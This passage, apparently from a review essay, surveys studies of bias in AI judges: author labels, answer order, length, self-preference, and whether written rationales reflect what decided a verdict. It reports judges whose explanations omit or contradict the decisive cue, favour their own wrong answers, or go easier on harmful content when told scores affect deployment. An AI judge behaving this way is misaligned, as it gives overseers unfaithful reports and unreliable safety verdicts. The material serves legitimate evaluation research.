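The prompt requires a structured output with the chosen answer first and the reason second, so the judge always writes its rationale after its verdict. The results therefore don't show whether a judge that reasons before deciding would be less biased or more open.

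The wording of the prompt also encourages judges to leave out the label. It tells the judge to consider correctness and clarity, then briefly explain why the chosen response is better. Because that question is about the texts, a judge answering in a sentence or two might reasonably not mention the label. I would not rely too heavily on this excuse, though, because Gemma and Qwen often mentioned labels under the same instructions.

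A label may sometimes be legitimate evidence. A 1950 explanation of a scientific question could well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source, so some of the shifts on ELI5 may be reasonable. This defense is much weaker for stories, which don't go out of date in the same way. Even when using the label is reasonable, the judge should mention it in the rationale if it determined the verdict. Whether a rationale that omits the label is unfaithful or only incomplete is disputed, as it is for omitted hints in the hint studies.

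With only 100 pairs per dataset, the small shifts are uncertain. GPT-4o's 6-point preference for human over AI authors on ELI5 could consist of eight flips one way and two the other, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The 30-point shift is much less likely to be chance. Even if 58 verdicts flipped toward 2025 and 28 toward 1950, a fair coin would give a split that uneven less than once in 500 tries. Neither paper describes a procedure for detecting mentions of the labels, which matters for borderline cases such as a rationale that calls an answer "modern" without giving its date.

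### Labels and newer judges

The judges in both papers date from 2024 and 2025, but later models also respond to labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with high reasoning effort where available. The judges rated sets of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, on a 7-point scale. The prompt attributed each set either to the judge itself or to another language model. The same sets scored an average of 0.43 points higher when attributed to the judge than when attributed to another model, regardless of their true source.

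Chae and colleagues also collected scores without labels, so they could tell a bonus for one label from a penalty for the other, which swapping labels alone can't do. Six judges raised the scores of sets labeled as their own and lowered the scores of the others. Only the increase was reliable for Claude Opus 4.7, and only the decrease for GPT-5.5. The researchers did not measure how often the judges acknowledged the labels.

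The effects in the newest models are smaller on average. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov wrote the documents, but some filenames credited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Compared with a neutral filename or Popov's first name, an AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon. It raised the average for Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.12, so not every model prefers human authors.

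Some individual documents showed larger effects than these averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a piece about junior chess in Wales 0.77 points higher when the filename named a rival model as the author than when it named no author. Popov told the judges to return only a number, so the experiment shows bias but not whether their explanations would have mentioned it.

### How the reasons change with the label

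*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) provides the best evidence on what judges write when a label changes their verdicts. The study used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one anecdote in 99 styles. Thirteen models and 556 people chose between an English translation of Queneau's version of a style and GPT-4's version. The models chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were reversed, a shift of 34.3 points. People's choices shifted by 13.7 points.

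In a second experiment, each of 14 models judged texts written by all 14. This produced 5,846 pairs of rationales in which the same judge discussed the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with the labels reversed. The verdict flipped in 32.5% of pairs, with a net shift of 25.8 percentage points toward the text labeled as human. These figures imply that about nine in ten flips went toward that text.

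The judges' reasons often flipped along with their verdicts. In the Cockney exercise, Mistral Medium 3 dismissed GPT-4's version as "standard English with occasional slang" when the label was correct, but called the same version "more natural and less forced" when the label credited a human. Three language models coded the rationales for six criteria, such as naturalness and fit with the genre. At least one criterion switched to favoring the other text in 96% of pairs where the verdict flipped, compared with about 1% of pairs where it stayed the same.

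Haverals and Martin note that their judges also chose first and explained afterward, and they treat the explanations as post hoc. Explanations inevitably depend somewhat on the choice, since the judge has to justify whichever text it picked. But these rationales leave out the label and also give opposite assessments of the same text, much like GPT-4's contradictory comparisons of the business etiquette answers. Tapwal and colleagues also track how the wording of explanations changes with author labels.

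Some cues do appear in the rationales. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source names and citation markers to one of two otherwise equivalent answers. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time, and many of the remaining verdicts were presumably ties. When the cited answer won, nearly all the rationales mentioned sources or citations, often describing the answer as better supported or easier to verify.

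Judges may mention citations more often than author labels because citations are part of the answer, while an author label is a separate note in the prompt. A judge that explains its choice by describing the winning text will mention the citations in it. Whether a cue sounds like a good reason may matter less, since an expert author also sounds like a good reason and GPT-4o never mentioned that label.

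### Reasoning before the verdict

In a few experiments, the judge writes its reasoning before its verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had five models from 2026 write a short explanation and then a verdict. In one test, they replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, putting a famous model's name on the worse answer and a weaker model's name on the better one. They count a judge as biased if it clearly changes over 5 more verdicts per 100 than it does when rerun on the same prompt. None of the five counted as biased in this test.

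This is the strongest evidence that author labels can stop swaying judges, but it doesn't show why. The reason could be that the models were newer than those in the Marioriyad studies, that they explained before giving a verdict, or that the prompt told them to ignore the assistants' names. Authority still mattered in another form, since a made-up citation on the better answer turned judges against it. Lukassen and colleagues point out, though, that distrusting a fake citation may be sound judgment.

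In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether responses were safe and planted a sentence about the consequences of the scores, for example that models with low scores would be retrained. Without this sentence, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses to one benchmark as unsafe. That fell to 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores would lead to wide deployment. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning traces, all written before the verdict, found no acknowledgment of the consequences.

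The 9.8-point drop is one of the largest in the study, and the same judge's average shifts across two safety benchmarks were only 2 to 3 points. The count of zero matches is suspicious because the search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", and it would be surprising if thousands of discussions of harmful content contained neither. The search may have missed matching text.

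Judges that can run code and inspect files sometimes leave a more useful record. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had such judges decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict, which overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. The note had more influence when the researchers credited it to an expert than to an earlier AI judge. The Marioriyad studies found a similar ranking of source labels.

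Another language model classified these failures by comparing each run with one that had no note. In 67% of the harmful flips by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion in its own words and then sided with the expert. In these cases, a reader who compared the reasoning with the verdict could see that something other than the evidence had decided it.

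## Position, length and self-preference bias when the judge reasons first

A judge that writes its reasons first could correct a bias before it gives a verdict, for example by finding that two answers make the same points or that the longer one repeats itself. It could also use the reasoning to justify an answer it already favored because of that answer's position, length or style. Most researchers have tested this by comparing verdicts with and without written reasoning, and a few have also read what the judges wrote.

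### Position bias in judges that explain first

To reduce position bias, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) proposed a template that has the judge explain its reasoning before giving its conclusion. Earlier prompts had asked for the explanation afterwards. A stronger version of the method samples several explanations and scores for each answer in each position.

Asking judges to explain first is far from a complete remedy for position bias. Zheng and colleagues told their judges to do this and to ignore the order of the answers, but the verdicts still often changed when the order was swapped. For each of the 80 opening questions in MT-bench, they had GPT-3.5 write two answers and asked three judges to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the first answer.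 Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers changed the assistants' names, so part of its bias was toward the name "Assistant A". The test was hard because the same model wrote both answers, and even people could not always tell them apart.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested position bias with 15 judges, 22 tasks and over 150,000 evaluations of answers from about 40 models. They measured whether a judge repeats its verdict on the same prompt, whether it keeps its verdict when the answers swap places, and whether it treats the two positions evenly. Chance could not explain the position bias they found, which varied a lot between judges and tasks. The bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on the length of the texts. Order therefore seems to matter most when the answers are close in quality.

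Many newer judges lean toward the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 comparisons of summaries. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 order-dependent comparisons, also mostly favoring the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 with a weaker lean. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, reports that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. An instruction to avoid position bias increased the lean by more than 5 points under one labeling scheme, so warning a judge about the bias may not reduce it.

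### What a flip shows about the rationale

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders and gives a rationale with each of its 200 verdicts. On 30 pairs, the preferred answer changes with the order. Order is then a *but-for cause* of both verdicts on each of those pairs, meaning that each verdict would have been different if the order had been reversed. If no rationale mentions order, 60 of the 200 rationales (30%) leave out a factor that decided the verdict.

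*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers and found that swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen 3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. These figures include cases where a judge declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other, so complete reversals may be less common.

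The other 140 rationales in the example may also omit a decisive factor, such as length. Order may have influenced some of the verdicts that didn't flip, if the judge had another sufficient reason for them.

The calculation ignores flips due to chance, which reruns of the same prompt can reveal. Let *p* be the probability that the judge prefers a given answer when that answer comes first, and *q* the probability when it comes second. Then

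chance of a flip after a swap = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average chance of a different verdict on a rerun = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

Subtracting the rerun rate from the swap rate leaves (p − q)². For a judge with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.4, swaps change the verdict 58% of the time and reruns change it 33% of the time. The difference is 25 points, though order moved the probability by 50 points, so the correction is conservative. If reruns changed 10 verdicts in 100, the earlier example would still have 20 flips to attribute to order, and 40 rationales that don't mention it.

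Judges differ greatly in how much of this correction they need. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a test-retest score of 0.992, but it was also among the most position-biased, so noise can hardly explain why its verdicts flip when the order changes. GPT-5-nano is close to the opposite case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed GPT-5-nano's decision in 57.8% of trials. But it sided with the first party 51.3% of the time, showing almost no lean toward either position. Random decisions would flip in 50% of trials and also show no lean, so GPT-5-nano's flip rate alone is weak evidence that order affected its decisions.

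*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which is mainly about predicting flips from a judge's internal states, reports that four judges' verdicts matched the reference on 60–69% of stable pairs but only 47–51% of flipping pairs. The figure for flipping pairs is less informative than it looks. When a verdict flips between two answers and one of them is correct, the judge is right in exactly one order, so its accuracy over both orders is 50%. The figure for stable pairs is more interesting because it shows that a judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong about a third of the time.

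Zheng and colleagues call a tie when the verdict flips with the order of the answers. This removes the net advantage of either position, but it can also discard correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026, not Shi and colleagues' study with the same main title) found that judging in both orders lowered accuracy for this reason by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better. Calling a flip a tie also leaves the developer with two rationales for opposite winners, neither of which explains the tie.

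### Does reasoning reduce position bias?

The most favorable evidence for reasoning first comes from switching reasoning on and off in the same model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) did this on samples from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs where the better answer is known, and found that reasoning made the judge more robust to every bias tested, including position and length.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with related models that don't reason at length, for example DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They used four sets of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. They then placed that answer first or second. The table gives the judges' accuracy in each case.

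| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3, better answer first / second | DeepSeek-R1, better answer first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 39% / 93% | 60% / 85% |
| Orca-DPO | 59% / 91% | 71% / 82% |
| Py-DPO | 61% / 93% | 76% / 79% |
| Truthy-DPO | 59% / 79% | 73% / 78% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that reasoning models prefer the later answer. DeepSeek-R1 does so on all four datasets, but the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 has the same preference, and much more strongly. On Emerton-DPO, the gap between the two positions is 54 points for V3 and 25 for R1. In their other comparison, training Llama 3.3 70B on R1's outputs reduced the size of its bias but also reversed its direction. On Emerton-DPO, the original model favored the first answer by 25 points, and the trained version favored the second by 11.

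Wang and colleagues also fixed the position of the better answer and measured how often the verdict matched a baseline run. On three of the four datasets, R1 kept its verdict slightly less often than V3, despite its smaller lean. Its changes were more evenly spread between the two positions, and some were probably random, since the settings allowed random variation. For rationales, these changes matter more than the smaller lean. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in a ranking of models, but each flip still leaves two rationales for opposite verdicts to explain.

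Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as the conclusion, because their training examples have that structure. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek models then favored the second answer more. The result fits their explanation, but V3, which wasn't trained to reason at length, reacted the same way, so the cause can't be specific to models that were.

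Reasoning helped far more on factual questions. Wang and colleagues gave the judges chemistry questions with ten options and moved the correct one between the first and last places. V3's accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, while R1's went from 92% to 91%. R1 could usually work out the answer, so it had no need to rely on position. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from resisting the position cue and how much from being better at chemistry. A judge can't calculate the right answer in this way when it evaluates an essay or a short story.

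A related position bias arises when a model must find information in one of several documents and may overlook it depending on where it appears. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models performed more evenly across positions on this task too. Again, the documents contain a correct answer.

Other experiments found that reasoning made position bias worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured the gap between a judge's two assessments of a pair, one in each order. It reports both the average gap and the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. Judges that didn't write their reasoning always had the lower average squared gap, even in settings where their average gap was higher. Written reasoning therefore led to more extreme cases of position bias. The result reversed when judges ranked a whole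 list of answers. Asking for the ranking directly gave the most position bias, and intermediate reasoning gave the least.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on economic choices, with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning first. The estimated position bias grew in size in all four when they reasoned first. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B, and went from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen 3 8B, a larger bias in the other direction. The paper suggests that the models may have been rationalizing the position bias. Reasoning also made their choices more deterministic, which could account for some of the increase. This would also fit the large gaps in the judging experiment, since a model that has argued for an option may commit to it more firmly, even if it first favored that option because of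 its position.

Giving a reasoning model more time to think doesn't clearly help either. In the legal study, reversing the order changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's decision in 18.1% of trials with a large thinking budget and 16.4% with a small one. The figures were 17.2% with medium reasoning and 13.8% with low for GPT-5.1, and 11.2% with either budget for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These percentages fit a sample of 116 cases, which would make the differences only two cases for Claude and four for GPT-5.1. The results are weak evidence that longer thinking does harm, but they show no sign of the improvement expected if it corrected the bias.

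A correlation between reasoning length and bias can be misleading, because the cue can affect both. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked judges to choose between an original machine learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. The order of the two designs affected the verdicts, and several models also reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of how models' values distort their numerical estimates. On eight of nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was less biased when it reasoned for longer. But models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavored. That first estimate may have caused both the longer reasoning and the lower bias, in which case making a model reason for longer would not reduce its bias.

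### Length and the claim of greater detail

Length is harder to separate from quality than order is, because longer answers are often better. A judge that favors them may be responding to extra facts, so its stated reason, "more detailed", may be accurate. If the longer answer to the egg question also explained how to adjust the time for eggs straight from the refrigerator, a judge could reasonably prefer it for its detail.

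The padded lists in the MT-bench study nearly separate length from detail, because the extra items only rephrased the existing ones. Zheng and colleagues also report that the judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the padding must have made the difference. All three judges explained themselves before choosing. In the molecular biology example, GPT-4 pointed out the redundancy and chose the shorter answer. Claude-v1 called the padded answer more in-depth and praised it for saying who coined the term "central dogma". The shorter answer gave the same information in the same words, so that reason can't have distinguished the two, as a reader can confirm by comparing them.

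The phrase "more detailed" is harder to classify. Claude-v1 may have favored the longer answer first and then justified that preference with a more acceptable reason. Or the length may have made the answer seem more detailed, and this mistaken impression may have led to the verdict. Zaman and Srivastava would call the rationale incomplete in the second case. Padding experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, because both would produce the same verdict and the same words.

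Ye and colleagues used a language model to pad the worse answer in each pair, instructing it not to add any information, and then had the judge compare the pair again. A judge that switched to the padded answer was therefore making a mistake. But in their printed example, a three-line calculation of a dot product becomes a chatty monologue with phrases like "ya know?". A judge might reject that answer because of its tone, which would hide a preference for length.

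On this kind of test, the judge in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* did worst without thinking first, when its verdicts stayed the same only 73.86% of the time on average. Reasoning should help more with padding than with order, because a judge that works through both answers can notice repetition, but nothing in either text would alert it to an effect of order.

Tapwal and colleagues held content fixed more strictly by using identical summaries with cues of verbosity or confidence. These cues reliably shifted the rankings and the explanations. Because the summaries were identical, differences in the explanations can't reflect differences in what the summaries cover.

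Another way to separate bias from quality is to compare the judges' preferences with people's on the same pairs. The 2026 *Judging the Judges* did this for formatting, which, like length, can reflect real quality because headings and bullet points can make an answer easier to read. People preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, but four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. If formatting helped readers that much, people should have favored it about as often. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 for one judge and from 0.68 to 0.49 for a Claude model. This was the most consistent reduction among the remedies tested, but it left well over half of the bias in place.

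### Self-preference and real quality

Self-preference is the hardest of the three biases to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. The researchers concluded that their data could not establish whether the judges had a self-preference bias. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which they considered difficult.

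Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the problem by using questions with answers that can be checked: mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others, with no names attached. Chen and colleagues looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct and calculated two rates:

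legitimate self-preference = cases where the judge prefers its own correct answer ÷ all cases where it prefers its own answer

harmful self-preference = cases where the judge prefers its own wrong answer ÷ all cases where only the rival is correct.

On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate rate of 97.3% and a harmful rate of 86.2%. Both rates could be high because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. When it preferred its own answer, that answer was nearly always right, but in the few cases where only the rival's answer was right, it usually still preferred its own. Stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates. Chen and colleagues see this as overconfidence. Selection may also contribute, since the questions a strong model gets wrong are likely to be hard ones, where it would struggle to recognize the correct answer whoever wrote it.

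They then compared three kinds of judge: a model that could output only a verdict, the same model writing its reasoning first, and a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length. The table gives harmful self-preference on the mathematics questions.

| Base model | Verdict only | Reasoning first | Related long-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
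| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

The first two columns are a fair comparison because they use the same model, but the third changes both the model and the length of the reasoning. The long-reasoning models also judged answers they had written themselves, so they faced a different set of mistakes. Some of the averages depend on very few cases. Qwen2.5-32B's rates against individual rivals include 100%, 75% and 71.4%, figures typical of a handful of questions.

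The effect goes in the same direction for all five models, so reasoning probably does help judges reject their own wrong answers to math problems. It is less clear whether reasoning makes them favor their own answers less. A judge limited to a one-word verdict can't work through a calculation, so it will miss errors no matter who wrote the answer. Chen and colleagues also ran each comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, so a judge that became less consistent would appear to favor its own answers less.

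Chen and colleagues' harmful rate doesn't separate self-preference from general error. If a judge is just as likely to accept a similar wrong answer from another model, its mistake has nothing to do with authorship. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests for this with a matched control group of judgments that don't include the judge's own answer. It found that judges' uncertainty creates some of the apparent self-preference in earlier results. With the control in place, it found only limited evidence that reasoning first reduces the bias. The two studies may not conflict, because reasoning could make judges better at spotting errors in general, which would lower the harmful rate, but do little about any preference that remains after accounting for those errors.

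Researchers also disagree about what causes that remaining preference. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found a linear correlation between how well a model recognizes its own writing and how strongly it prefers it. That suggests recognition might matter, though a correlation can't show that it causes the preference. Chen and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that models assign higher probabilities to text in a familiar style and rate it more highly for that reason.

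A judge that favors an answer because it recognizes the answer as its own could in principle report this in its rationale. If the judge responds only to familiarity, it might write that an answer "reads naturally" and have no information that would let it say more. The rationale would still omit the factor that decided the verdict, but asking the judge to be more candid wouldn't fix that. The experiments with false author labels don't settle which explanation is right, because they test the effect of telling the judge who wrote a text, and a judge can favor a familiar style without being told.

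### What biased judges write

Most of these comparisons measured verdicts, so they can show that reasoning reduced a bias but not whether the rationales became more faithful. If reasoning cut the number of flips from 30 pairs to 15, half as many rationales would omit a decisive order effect, but the remaining ones could be just as misleading as before, and perhaps more convincing because they are longer.

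Wang and colleagues read the hidden thinking of DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama model trained on its outputs, though mainly for other biases. In one experiment, they added a false statement that most people favored the wrong answer, and R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO fell from 73% to 37%. They describe a recurring pattern in which the model began evaluating the answers itself, found that its view conflicted with the supposed majority's, and gradually changed its criteria until they supported the majority's choice, while still presenting the result as its own judgment. When they inserted the irrelevant sentence "Answer A will go hiking this weekend", R1 got stuck trying to interpret it. These are selected examples without counts, but they show that a reader of the thinking can sometimes see a cue influencing the model. Unlike a majority opinion or a stray sentence, answer order isn't stated in the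 text, so a model can follow it without ever reading a sentence about it.

*Tampered ML* has the most systematic evidence on rationales alongside position bias. When a judge picked the original design in one of the two orders, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the judge's rationale and a description of the flaw they had planted, and asked it whether the rationale identified that flaw. The more capable judges identified the flaw over 86% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92.0% of the time, even though it had one of the most visible position biases in the study.

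These rationales are sound, since the flaw is real and a good reason to reject the design. They may also be partly faithful, because finding the flaw could well have led to the verdict. But in cases where the same judge chose the flawed design after the order was swapped, the flaw alone wasn't enough to decide the verdict. The order may have affected whether the judge noticed the flaw or how much weight it gave it.

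## Removing, editing or fixing the reasoning before the verdict

Researchers can test whether a rationale influences the verdict by altering the rationale. They cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, or make the judge commit to part of it in advance, then check whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same under all these changes, the rationale probably did not help produce it.

### Cutting reasoning short and planting mistakes

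Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual versions of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, most three to six sentences long. In the truncation test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what was left. If the model already gave its final answer with no reasoning or after one sentence, the rest of the chain came after the decision.

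Answers with the full chain of reasoning differed from answers with no chain more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

In the editing test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original model first multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the other model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. It was clearly using its written reasoning here. The datasets ranked in almost the same order in this test as in the truncation test.

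Two further tests ruled out other ways the chain might be helping. Replacing it with a string of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from extra computing time alone. Rewording the chain made little difference, so the model wasn't encoding useful information in its choice of words.

Reasoning can also change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, yet that dataset showed the second-strongest dependence on the reasoning. The reasoning changed answers for the worse about as often as for the better. A judge that is equally accurate with and without a rationale may therefore still be relying on it.

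To truncate the reasoning in the egg example, a researcher would stop the judge before it writes that B is clearer and ask for a verdict. If the judge already picks B, it didn't need the sentence about clarity to reach that verdict. The sentence could still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues also point out, because a reason written after a decision can be the real one. To test editing, the researcher would change the sentence to praise A's clarity and let the judge continue. A switch to A would show that the sentence affects the verdict, but the judge could still have originally written it about B because of B's length.

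A count of changed answers misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) uses a version of the truncation test based on probabilities. For an answer *a*, a question *q* and reasoning steps *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the importance of step *i* and everything after it is

log p(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) − log p(*a* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose a judge gives B a probability of 0.6 after its first sentence and 0.9 after its full rationale. It picks B both times, so counting changed verdicts shows no effect. The formula gives log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, because the later sentences made the judge more confident in B.

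The last sentence of a rationale needs special care in both tests because models almost always state their answer there. A judge that has just written "B is better overall" will naturally output B. Deleting or reversing that sentence may well change the verdict, but only because the sentence already states it.

Model size also affected how much answers depended on the written reasoning. On seven of the eight datasets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on addition, larger models depended less on their reasoning, and all models depended on it less when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes little difference when a model can already predict the answer without it. These models are old and were not trained to reason at length. But if the pattern holds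 for judges, the rationale should affect the verdict least when a strong judge compares two answers of clearly different quality.

### Judges without written reasons

The most drastic truncation removes the rationale altogether. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* did this with 13 judges, using a set of tests called SAGE. Under the main prompt, judges are asked to give a detailed explanation and then a verdict; under a second prompt, only the verdict. Each judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, for 650 questions with six answers each. A pair counts as unstable if the verdicts for the two orders don't match, whether because of position bias or chance.

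In the easier half of SAGE, six models of very different ability wrote the six answers. In the harder half, one model wrote all six answers, so they are close in quality. The table gives the percentage of unstable pairs for eight of the judges.

| Judge | Easier pairs, with / without reasons | Harder pairs, with / without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 / 8.2 | 25.0 / 24.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6 / 12.9 | 38.8 / 38.6 |
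| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 / 14.2 | 39.6 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2 / 18.0 | 41.3 / 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 / 19.1 | 41.5 / 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 / 12.9 | 46.7 / 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 / 15.2 | 50.2 / 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 / 36.4 | 57.3 / 62.5 |

Removing the reasons made ten of the 13 judges less stable on the easier pairs. On the harder pairs, seven became less stable and six more stable, though some of these changes were tiny. The paper attributes this pattern to weaker judges needing to write out their reasons while some of the strongest do not. That fits Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro but few of the other judges. Qwen3 4B, one of the smallest judges, hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini had the second-worst score on the harder pairs and improved by 8.5 points when it didn't write reasons. DeepSeek-V3, the paper's example of a strong judge, was less stable than Qwen3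 30B, its example of a weak one, when both wrote reasons.

The small changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 have another likely explanation. Both are reasoning models, so telling them to output only the verdict probably removed the visible rationale but left the hidden thinking in place. For these judges, the experiment is weak evidence about whether reasoning matters, though it suggests that the rationale shown to the user adds little to the verdict's stability.

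The large changes show that asking for reasons affects the verdicts of judges such as Qwen3 30B, which would be odd if the reasons played no part in the verdict. But these changes are totals over thousands of comparisons, so they don't show how many individual verdicts changed. A judge could be equally unstable under both prompts and still give different verdicts on many of the pairs, just as reasoning on the logic questions changed many answers but barely changed accuracy. When reasons make a judge more stable, they may do so by giving it a standard argument to repeat, whether or not that argument reflects what it detected in the answers.

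### When the verdict copies the prose

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied the moment when a judge outputs its verdict. The judges checked facts and did not compare answers. Each received a claim with evidence that annotators had collected, and had to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. The output format put the reasoning before the verdict.

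Xu checked whether "conflicting" was a close second choice when a judge took a side on a claim that the dataset labels as conflicting. For one judge, gpt-oss-120b, Xu recorded the probability of each possible next word at the point where the verdict begins. Over 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge took a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely continuations. Xu concludes that the judge had already committed to a verdict in its prose and that the verdict word only transcribed it.

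This is good evidence that the judge decides before it writes the verdict word, but it doesn't show how much earlier. The judge might have reached its conclusion by working through the evidence sentence by sentence, or it might have settled on "refutes" before its first sentence and written everything else in support. Either would leave the verdict word with a probability near 1. Xu's measurement also doesn't remove or edit the prose, so it can't prove that the prose controls the verdict. Planting an argument for the opposite side just before the verdict would test that. Even if the prose does control the verdict, the prose may omit what shaped it, as many chains in the hint studies did.

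The same effect may help explain a result in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The researchers averaged all of a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. With this method, judges without written reasoning were more accurate than judges with it in 30 of 40 comparisons. Averaging can only help if the probability is spread over several scores, and arguing for one verdict first may put all of it on a single score.

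Xu had judges list the evidence for and against a claim, then decide with that list in front of them. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of those its own list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of the 33 claims on which Claude Sonnet 5 took a side. These lists usually contained two opposing items. A judge can reasonably list counterevidence and find it outweighed, but these judges had been told not to reduce a mixed case to one side. The written evidence was therefore available to the judges but did not settle their verdicts.

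There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The "conflicting" labels come from the dataset, and when two reviewers relabeled 20 claims, they never both labeled the same claim "conflicting". Verdicts also varied with the system running the model. When two providers ran gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt and settings meant to remove randomness, the verdicts differed on 22% of claims. Editing tests therefore need the same rerun baseline as order-swap tests, measured on the same system.

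### Fixing the criteria or the evidence in advance

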